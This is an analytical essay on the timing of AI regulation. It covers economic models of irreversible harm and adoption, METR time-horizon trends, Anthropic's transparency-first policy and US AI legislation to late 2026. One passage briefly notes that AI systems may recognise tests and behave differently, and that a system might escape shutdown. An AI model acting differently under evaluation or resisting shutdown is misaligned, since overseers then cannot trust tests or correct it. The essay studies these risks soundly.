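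Winter and Bullock expect these measures to be very little work for the companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. They also think preparation would help under very different kinds of ownership. If Aschenbrenner is right and the United States hurriedly creates a national AI project, trained officials will run it better. If the technology remains in many hands, as the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin hopes, a government with good alternatives will be less tempted to centralise it in an emergency.

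Preparation may not preserve the power to regulate as reliably as the example assumes. The administration abandoned the Biden rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. If registration reduces *q* without eliminating it, it must lower *q* by more than 1/6 to be worth its cost of 5. The remaining *q* must also be below 1/6 for registration to stay better than an immediate licence. A register that Congress establishes by statute is therefore worth considerably more than one that the next president can cancel, even if both collect the same information.

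Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and political effort on preparation, because even a 5% chance of it helping with a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would justify it. This argument is convincing for the salaries of a few hundred experts, which are trivial by comparison, but less so for political effort. A legislature can pass only so many difficult bills, and one that has used up its goodwill on preparation may not be able to pass the licence.

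### Private precaution and the effective date

In the licensing example, nobody outside the legislature reacts to when the law is passed. Fagan and Khan model laws that prevent or soften a crisis, such as a flood or a financial crash, where citizens do react and can take precautions that make the law more effective.

The lawmakers begin by announcing the date *t* on which the law will take effect. Citizens then choose a level of precaution, θ, and pay for it themselves. The crisis arrives at an unknown time. Until then, everyone enjoys a steady benefit *u*. If the crisis comes before the law, the benefit falls to zero. If the law is already in force, it falls only to some lower level *v*. Precaution also makes it less likely that a crisis will happen at all, but only after the law has taken effect. When the cost of precaution is ½θ², the citizens' best choice simplifies to

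θ = ((*u* − *v*) / *r*) × ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−*rw*) *f*(*w*) d*w*

where *r* is the discount rate and *f*(*w*) describes how likely the crisis is to arrive at each time *w*. The integral counts only crises that arrive after the law takes effect, so a later date makes precaution less worthwhile. If, for example, the crisis were equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, moving the date from the end of year one to the end of year six would cut precaution by more than half.

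The best date to act is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens took the same precautions no matter when the government acted. Fagan and Khan illustrate this with a sea wall. Residents who expect the wall soon stay and repair their houses, which makes the wall more valuable, but they have no reason to do so if they expect it only after the flood. However, a government that builds too early may put the wall in the wrong place or find that it was never needed. People also take fewer precautions when they expect the government to protect them generously.

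A licensing law could have a similar effect on AI laboratories. If they knew it would apply next year, they might hire security staff and improve their testing to prepare. In the licensing example, acting now would be the better choice if the laboratories made preparations worth more than 10 that they would make only for an immediate rule. The effect would be weaker if managers expected the government to take over their company, because they would have little reason to spend money on qualifying for a private licence.

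This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that precaution is useless until the law is in force, but a laboratory that protects its weights from thieves reduces the danger at once. The second is that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing. A company that expects to profit from a risky release may use the time before a law takes effect to release as much as it can. Announcing a date would then bring forward some of the harm the law was meant to prevent.

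Waiting to pass a law may also affect how companies invest. Rinehart acknowledges that the regulator's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for the companies it may regulate. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* suggests that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. Spending on AI infrastructure is growing rapidly, with little sign that uncertainty is holding it back. Laboratories may be more hesitant to spend money on expensive safety measures if they cannot tell which ones a future law will require.

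### Differences between a legislature and an investor

A company that postpones a factory normally keeps its money and can choose again next year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. It is one only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a real choice still to make. A legislature often cannot be sure of any of these. The people who decide in the second period may belong to another party and want different things, so today's majority cannot count on them to adopt the licence even if the laboratories stay private.

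The companies can also deliberately make later action harder. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren studied when regulators should rule on a business activity before it begins and when they should judge it afterwards. *When to Step in*, Bocconi University's summary of their work, uses the example of Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which regulators approved and critics later condemned. A merged company can combine its businesses so thoroughly that separating them becomes very expensive. Where companies can do this, regulators have more reason to act beforehand.

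An AI laboratory can similarly put its work beyond a regulator's reach by publishing a model's weights. It may have good commercial or scientific reasons to publish, but the effect on *q* is the same. In the licensing example *q* was fixed, but in practice the companies a lawmaker wants to license may be able to raise it during the delay.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also found an advantage in leaving the regulator free to intervene later. Companies behave better if they expect to be judged on the results, but only if they believe the regulator will act, and some will abandon useful projects for fear of an expensive reversal. Bocconi University reports that the two economists favour regulating in advance in digital markets, where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are both high, and more flexibility in industries where regulators can learn from results and undo mistakes cheaply.

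Investors can usually learn from the market, such as by looking up the price of widgets, whether or not they invest, but a legislature may learn how well AI laboratories secure their weights only if a law compels them to disclose it. The laboratories can also offer to supply the information voluntarily. *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (Awad, 2022) models lobbyists who persuade impatient legislators to delay a vote by promising sufficiently precise information later. Legislators who delay an AI bill because of such a promise should ask for a date and a list of what the company will disclose. Otherwise they may know no more when they vote, despite having given up the early benefits of the rule.

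The case for deciding late also depends on how far a technology has developed. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini et al.) compares laws fixed in advance with laws set after the government has seen the technology. The flexible system did better at intermediate stages of development, when the law needs to change, but the fixed system did better at early stages, when governments find it hardest to commit themselves. If a government can rewrite the rules after a company has invested, the company may fear that the government will take the profits, and invest less.

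AI companies have some reason for that fear, since Sanders has proposed to take half their stock. An early statute that settled what the state may and may not take could therefore be valuable, even if the technical rules came later. Anderlini and his co-authors also found that fixed laws can encourage too much research and growth, which may be a serious drawback for a technology that some people want to slow down.

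The probability of a takeover is the hardest number in the licensing example to defend, because no country has yet taken over a frontier AI developer and there is no record to estimate it from. Suppose one legislator puts the probability at 10% and another at 60%, and they agree on everything else. The first would prefer licensing now, which is worth 60 to waiting's 54, while the second would prefer waiting, which is worth 24 to licensing's 10. More argument about the costs and benefits of licensing would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on those. Registering the laboratories first would not satisfy both of them either, because it is better than licensing now only if the probability of a takeover is above 37.5%.

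The licence may also change the probability of a government takeover. Officials who could already refuse permission to train a model might lose interest in owning the company. If this reduced the probability from 50% to 40%, licensing now would be worth 30, the same as waiting. But an expensive licence could also weaken some laboratories until they needed a public rescue. If that raised the probability to 60%, licensing now would be worth only 10.

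## What waiting costs when harm cannot be undone

The harm that laboratories cause before a rule arrives was an assumption in the licensing example. Economists who model risky technologies try to calculate it. They focus on harm that continues even after everyone has recognised it, because people cannot stop using the technology that causes it. In their models, waiting means holding back from using the technology. Without regulation, companies usually start using it too soon, so an argument for using AI slowly is normally an argument for regulating it early.

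### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy whose many sectors all start with an old technology. Each can switch to a new one, which improves faster but may bring a disaster, meaning that its capabilities turn out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Once it arrives, society would want every sector to return to the old technology, but each sector that has switched is unable to switch back with probability η. In the paper's example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

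Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Society gives it a probability μ, which falls as quiet time passes:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), therefore shrink by the same proportion every year, about 10% if λ is 0.1, whether everyone uses the new technology or nobody does.

A sector should switch as soon as

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

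*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output the sector would get now by using the new technology. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. Its first term is the value of the future output the old technology would have produced, where ρ is the discount rate and *g*ₒ is the old technology's growth rate. The second term is the value of continuing with the new technology, which grows at *g*ₙ and does damage of δ for every α it produces. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where damage is greater than output, so the second term is negative and subtracting it makes the loss larger.

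If η were zero, a sector could always switch back, so it should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. When switching may be irreversible, the least dangerous sectors should go first and the others should follow as fear of a disaster fades. Under reasonable conditions, few sectors switch at first, and adoption accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a disaster does more harm in sectors that cannot switch back to the old technology. A short delay also loses comparatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% prior probability and would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors would be unable to switch back, and damage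 ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that damage keeps pace with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the exercise with damage that stays constant as the technology improves. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth makes it happen sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman think growing damage better fits most feared AI dangers. This is plausible for hacking, since a more capable model can break into more networks, but a chatbot that discourages pupils from learning to write may not do more damage when it gets better at physics.

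The model also works only if the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate. At higher growth rates, the future becomes infinitely valuable and the calculation gives no usable answer. The model therefore cannot cover the economy that Hanson expects after a transition, which would double every few months.

### A sector that should wait eleven years

Suppose, for illustration, that a sector has α = 1, δ = 1.5 and η = 0.5. The discount rate is 5%, the old technology grows by 1% a year, and the new one starts out 10% better. The prior probability of a disaster is 30%, and λ is 0.1.

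If the new technology grows by 3% a year, switching at once would add 0.1 to annual output, where 1 is the old technology's annual output. The chance of a disaster in the first year is about 3%, and the chance of one that leaves the sector stuck is about 1.5%. A stuck sector would lose 25 years' worth of old output and suffer net damage worth another 27.5, for a total of 52.5. The expected loss is 1.5% of 52.5, or about 0.79, which is nearly eight times the gain. The expected loss and the gain become equal after about 11 years without a disaster.

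| Illustrative results | New technology grows 3% a year | New technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from switching at once | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss from switching at once | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| When society should switch | 11.0 years | 12.2 years |
| Probability of a disaster by then | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| When a firm that bears two-thirds of the damage would switch | 5.9 years | 4.7 years |

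A firm switches to the new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. In the example, faster growth makes this worse, since society should wait longer while the firm wants to start sooner. At 3% growth, the firm switches about five years too early. If the legislature has no rule in place when the firm is ready to switch, the expected loss in this sector over those years, discounted to the day of the switch, is roughly two-thirds of one year's output under the old technology.

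A tax on using the new technology could make the firm wait. In the example, the tax would start at 37.5% of the sector's output with the new technology and fall to about 16% by year 11, as a disaster became less likely. But regulators would need to know the damage in every sector to set such taxes. A single tax for the whole economy works only if the sectors that endanger society most also endanger themselves most. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. For such cases, they suggest banning the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others choose whether to use it. They prove that, in their model, some such ban is always better than no regulation, provided no firm bears all the damage it causes.

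### Learning about harm by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms just by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans objected that people may discover these harms only by using the technology. His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a regulator who chooses how much of the economy uses AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of the economy that used it, from zero under a complete ban to 100% under universal use.

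Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 2, and that the regulator gives the second period a weight of 0.9. A regulator who thinks there is a 52% chance of harm expects a loss of 0.04 from using AI for one period, and would ban it if there were nothing to learn. But if people can stop using AI after discovering harm, universal use in the first period is a worthwhile experiment. There is a 48% chance that AI proves harmless, and the second period then brings a benefit worth 0.9 today. The expected value of the experiment is therefore 0.48 × 0.9 − 0.04, or about 0.39.

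If people cannot stop using a harmful AI, the share of the economy that adopted it will keep suffering the harm. The regulator then has to weigh what it could learn from wider use against the harm that wider use would make permanent.

| Believed chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if nothing can be learned | If use reveals harm and is reversible | If use reveals harm and is irreversible |
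|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 52% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 60% | None | 100% | None |

(The January 2024 draft misprints two of the formulas for these shares, so the table works them out from Gans's payoffs.)

Learning about AI's harms through use generally favours faster adoption, most strongly when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, an optimistic regulator who expects to learn more slows adoption, while a mildly pessimistic one may allow a limited trial. In what Gans calls lab learning, by contrast, tests reveal harm at the same rate however many people use AI. Nobody then has to use AI early to produce information, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should delay it.

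The two papers disagree about whether society can learn about a harm without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it can, mostly for simplicity by their own account, and they concede that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. They also assume that damage grows with the technology, while Gans keeps it fixed, but this difference matters less to the disagreement. A regulator who learned only through use would have a reason to allow some use even if later versions were more dangerous.

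### Which harms appear before use

The choice between these assumptions has to be made separately for each harm. Gans's fits best where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes good essays, but to learn whether pupils stop learning to write, they have to follow whole schools for several years. Gans's similar example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test but changes behaviour once everyone uses it. His assumption also suits job losses, because they depend on what employers do with the technology.

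Tests before release can reveal much more about dangerous abilities, as AISI's hacking tests did without attacking any real company. A regulator learns little about such harms from early release but may learn a great deal from a few months of testing. Gans himself notes that such screening is normal for medicines and building materials, and he favours making it more precise because it could be the most efficient way to learn.

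Loss of control over an AI system fits neither model well. Tests are less reliable if the system recognises them, as some current systems do. Wide use would be a more realistic test, but it could itself cause the disaster. Gans's regulator suffers one period of damage, learns from it and stops the use. That is reasonable for a bad teaching tool, but not for a system that nobody can shut down. State surveillance raises a related problem, since citizens may discover the abuse only once the government is using the system, and by then the government may be able to silence them.

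A developer can sometimes learn how people use a model before taking the irreversible step of publishing its weights. If it first offers the model through its own servers, it can study that use and withdraw the model if necessary. This provides much of what Gans wants from early use, with much less risk. But it works only if somebody collects the evidence and customers have not become so dependent on the service that the company is afraid to withdraw it.

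Lawmakers often won't know which kind of learning applies, so a rule that works tolerably under both is attractive. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks irreversible harm, and waiting delays the benefits. They find that a limit on how fast the firm may scale up, adjusted as time passes and evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the firm learns and whatever it wants. This standard is cautious, and a government that knew more about the harm could probably do better with a rule designed for that harm.

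### Lock-in to one kind of AI

Irreversibility can also come from research. A second paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), describes how the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. Companies then built civilian power stations on the design the Navy had advanced, and the alternatives fell behind. This is an example of what Collingridge called entrenchment.

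The usual remedy is to fund research on several designs, as Gans recommended in his paper on learning. His second paper gives a reason to concentrate on the leading design instead. More research might make that design so useful that its benefits outweigh its harm. This argument is most convincing if the harm stays about the same as the technology improves. If harm grows with capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, more funding for the leading design may only make matters worse.

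Gans also finds that making firms pay for the harm they cause often works better than banning a technology or line of research beforehand, because firms that expect to pay will take uncertain harm into account when they choose what to develop. Like liability in general, this approach depends on finding someone who can pay.

### Races between developers

A regulator may also cause harm by slowing developers down when haste is worthwhile. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses game theory to look for when this happens. In its model, teams race for a large prize, which goes to the first to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. A careful team spends resources on safety and moves at speed 1. A team that skips safety moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

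When the prize is close, it matters far more than the profits the teams earn along the way. Skipping safety makes a team *s* times as fast, but the team then loses its gains with probability *p*. Two careful teams share the prize. Two hasty teams also share it and get it sooner, but risk losing it, so haste is better for both only if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. A hasty team facing a careful one takes the whole prize, which makes haste tempting even when it is bad for both. Teams therefore settle on careful behaviour only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety makes a team 50% faster, haste is better for both when *p* is below 33%, but teams settle on careful behaviour only when *p* is above 78%.

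The figures in the next table are illustrative. They use that speed and count a careful team's half of the prize as 1.

| Chance of disaster from haste | Each team's gain if both are careful | Each team's gain if both are hasty | A hasty team's gain against a careful one | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Suppresses useful work |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Helps |
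| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Little, since teams are careful anyway |

In the middle row, both teams would gain from a rule that neither would follow alone, but in the top row the same rule would reduce each team's expected gains by a sixth.

When the prize is distant, teams' profits come mainly from their current products, and the chance of being caught cutting corners matters more than speed. Careful behaviour then often prevails, even where taking more risks would benefit everyone. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes monitor less in that situation.

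The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator needs to know than for deciding what to do in 2026. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*, and the leading companies fit neither case neatly because they sell products while racing for a future prize. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racing teams receive, and even where they spread the effects of a disaster more widely, they spread them among the racers. If haste also endangers the public, it is worthwhile over a smaller range than the formula gives. On the other hand, a careful team in their model gets none of the prize even when its hasty rival suffers a disaster. A careful company that could expect to finish the race after its rival failed would have a better reason to be patient.

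Ownership matters because it affects how many teams are racing. With more teams, a hasty one is more likely to win, so regulation helps over a wider range of risks when the prize is close. A law that binds five private companies may therefore be easier to justify than one that binds two, though it will be harder to enforce if some of the five are abroad.

### Warnings that come too late

Acemoglu and Lensman's society becomes more confident that a technology is safe with each year in which nothing goes wrong. This makes sense if today's technology is the same kind of thing as last year's. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give reasons to doubt that it is in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They describe AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict from the parts alone. New abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and a small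 fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it.

If every new generation of models differed enough to put the probability of disaster back to 30%, society would learn nothing from years without a disaster. In the sector that should wait 11 years at 3% growth, the right delay would then be about 35 years, when the new technology would have improved enough to justify a risk that was still 30%. Before relying on the good record of earlier systems, a regulator should ask how similar the next one is to them. But a regulator should not discard all past evidence just because the systems are complex. Some apparent jumps in ability, such as the one in the hacking tests, look less sudden in finer measurements, which a regulator could track.

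Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Early in an epidemic, officials know little about the disease, but closing a border may keep it out. By the time they know more, the disease has already crossed the border and closing it achieves much less. Harm multiplies as it spreads during a delay, while the burden of acting early often grows steadily. Suppose a fault in a popular AI system affects ten organisations and the number doubles every week. After ten weeks it affects 10,240. A precaution that costs $1 million a week would have cost $10 million over the same period.

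Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards when a test's interim results show a dangerous ability, before the final report. This is sound advice for faults in systems connected to power grids, banks or each other, and they treat the degree of connection as central. The advice is weaker for harms that spread slowly or stay in one place. Precautions can also cause losses that grow each year, for example if a rule delays a cure or a method that other researchers would have built on.

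### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The models so far mostly concern output. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts years of life, and considers when to launch superintelligence rather than when to pass a law. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone were as high as 97%.

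Delaying advanced AI makes sense if its risk is falling, but people die in the meantime. In one basic model, if the initial risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, the best delay is a little over three years. More elaborate versions often favour moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about its safety by studying the system itself.

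The results depend heavily on the promise of 1,400 years of life and on Bostrom's decision to count only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all later generations, but he leaves their interests for future work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, he mentions the danger that a pause exempting national security would move AI work from companies to the military.

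Bostrom's models also mostly treat the speed of safety research as known. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers what happens when it is uncertain. A government that promises to keep the risk below a ceiling then cannot say when development will finish, and promising a date instead leaves the size of the risk unknown. A legislature that writes both promises into one law may be unable to keep them.

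### What the models leave out about ownership

None of these models includes a choice between private, public and open ownership. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, a single representative household receives all the output and suffers all the damage, so it makes no difference whether one company or a million people own the new technology. Gans's regulator adds up benefits regardless of who gets them. Han and colleagues give the prize to the fastest team but do not address what the winner could do to everyone else. Bostrom explicitly sets aside who would gain most from a successful launch.

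Yet ownership would change numbers that are fixed in the models, starting with η, the chance of being stuck. Suppose the sector that should wait 11 years when η is 0.5 could rent its AI from a company able to withdraw it, which lowered η to 0.1. The sector should then switch after about 1.8 years. If it instead used freely copied weights that nobody could recall, and η rose to 0.9, it should wait about 15 years. These figures are again illustrative, and a company's ability to withdraw a model matters little if the company doesn't want to use it. But they suggest that a legislature can't know how long a sector should wait without knowing how AI will be distributed, even if it agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about everything else.

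Ownership also determines how much of the damage the decision-maker bears. A tax can make a private firm take harm to strangers into account, but a ministry that uses AI for surveillance would pay the tax to its own government. The models assume a planner who wants the best for everybody. When the state owns the technology, courts, elections and a free press would have to make the government act that way in practice.

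The models also measure irreversible harm as lost output or lost lives, in a society that otherwise keeps its ability to choose. A company or government that used AI to entrench its own power would damage that ability. Output might keep growing, and the people harmed might know exactly what had gone wrong, but they could switch back only if the AI's owner agreed.

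## How quickly governments can act, and why acting later can be harder

A government gains from waiting to regulate AI only if it can act once it knows more. Officials have to recognise the evidence, legislators have to agree on a rule, and somebody has to build an agency that can apply it. The agency then has to enforce the rule against companies that may resist, and AI models keep improving throughout this process.

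In the licensing example, the licence worked as soon as the legislature learned who owned the laboratories. Suppose instead that society misses a share ℓ of the second-period benefit of 100 while the government gets the licence working. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (100(1 − ℓ) − 40) = 30 − 50ℓ, compared with 20 for a licence now, so waiting is worse once ℓ exceeds one fifth. If the second period lasted five years and the benefit were spread evenly across it, a one-year delay would make the two options equal. An early licence also takes time to set up, and if it brought no benefit in the first period, it would be worth only 10. Waiting would then still be better as long as the later delay was under two years. These figures are again illustrative.

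Real delays can easily be that long. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. California took almost two years to get from the first bill to a law in force, even though one party controlled the whole state government and the law mostly requires developers to disclose information.

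### What METR's doubling time measures

The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues at METR found applies to AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

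*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. If *b* were 1, for illustration, a model with that horizon would complete a three-hour task 90% of the time and a task of just under seven hours 80% of the time.

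Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found a doubling time of about seven months in METR's original paper on the measure. The two rates lead to very different results over the time a legislature needs to pass a law.

| Delay before a rule takes effect | Growth in the horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
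| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |

Nobody knows whether the faster trend will last another two years. If it did, a 27-hour horizon would become about 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work by one person.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, though people often mistake it for how long the model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model should be compared with a new employee or a freelancer, because the people who set the human completion times knew little about each project beforehand. The horizon also averages over uneven results. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

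METR's tasks have mostly been well-defined ones that a computer can mark. The November update added some that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them.

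The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way would put the yearly increase between eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of growth at the current rate.

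However, the same tenfold increase isn't always equally hard. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this casts more doubt on the growth before then than on the growth since.

The most serious objection for a lawmaker is that performance on benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. Naam is criticizing extrapolations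 from another index of AI ability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against those than against METR's own measurements.

If Naam is right, legislators have longer to prepare for AI's effects on office work than METR's chart suggests, but not necessarily for hacking, where results are as easy to check as on METR's tasks. A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times the harm, and it doesn't show who owns a model or whether the model obeys its owner. METR's figure is most useful as a rough guide to how quickly evidence goes out of date. If a committee hears evidence about this January's models and its rule takes effect next January, the rule will apply to models with about ten times the horizon.

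### Amodei's case for transparency first and binding rules later

Anthropic followed a strategy of limited early rules and stricter later ones, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected AI to become capable of producing biological weapons or of behaving dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It had also learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could use up most of the compliance effort on minor matters and miss some of the biggest risks. A legislature would find it much harder than a company to revise such a list.

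Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei planned for lawmakers to use that evidence to write precise rules once the risks were clearer. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's policy page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

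Amodei wants the United States to regulate the most capable models as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or have it withdrawn. He says AI may soon need much stricter rules, like those for nuclear material, but he would not write them yet. He worries that the government's first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

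Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies his rules would cover, so his motives matter. The rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Small rivals would be exempt, so it is hard to dismiss the plan as an attempt to keep newcomers out. But Anthropic already has a large safety staff and would find compliance easier than some of its big competitors. His argument about timing is stronger than his stake in the outcome might suggest, because by making it he commits Anthropic to accepting rules it earlier thought premature.

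### What became law in the United States

The American record since 2025 is a fair test of his strategy because lawmakers got new evidence and had several months to use it.

| Date | Event | Legal effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Binds frontier developers |
| September 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill for compulsory testing | None |
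| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | State law |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack that had defeated every earlier model | None |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Binds federal agencies but is voluntary for developers |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft AI bill | None |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act reaches the House as H.R. 9925 | None |
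| August 2026 | The administration completes its voluntary testing framework | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | None |
| September 2026 | Senators negotiate a bill that would let the government block unsafe models | None |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | They take control in January 2027 |

The state laws are the only binding American statutes in this sequence. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic. Amodei also lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Anthropic wants federal penalties to rise with a company's worldwide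 revenue and with repeated violations.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for only voluntary government testing of AI models. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer their models. The government would get access for up to 30 days before a developer released a model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and nobody can enforce it against the government in court. A later president could cancel it, as Trump cancelled President Biden's order.

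An official said the White House's framework for testing AI models was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not released it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Legislators who wanted to know whether voluntary testing worked therefore had no public terms to read.

Congress produced drafts, including a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The 269-page proposal would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years. House Democrats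 rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

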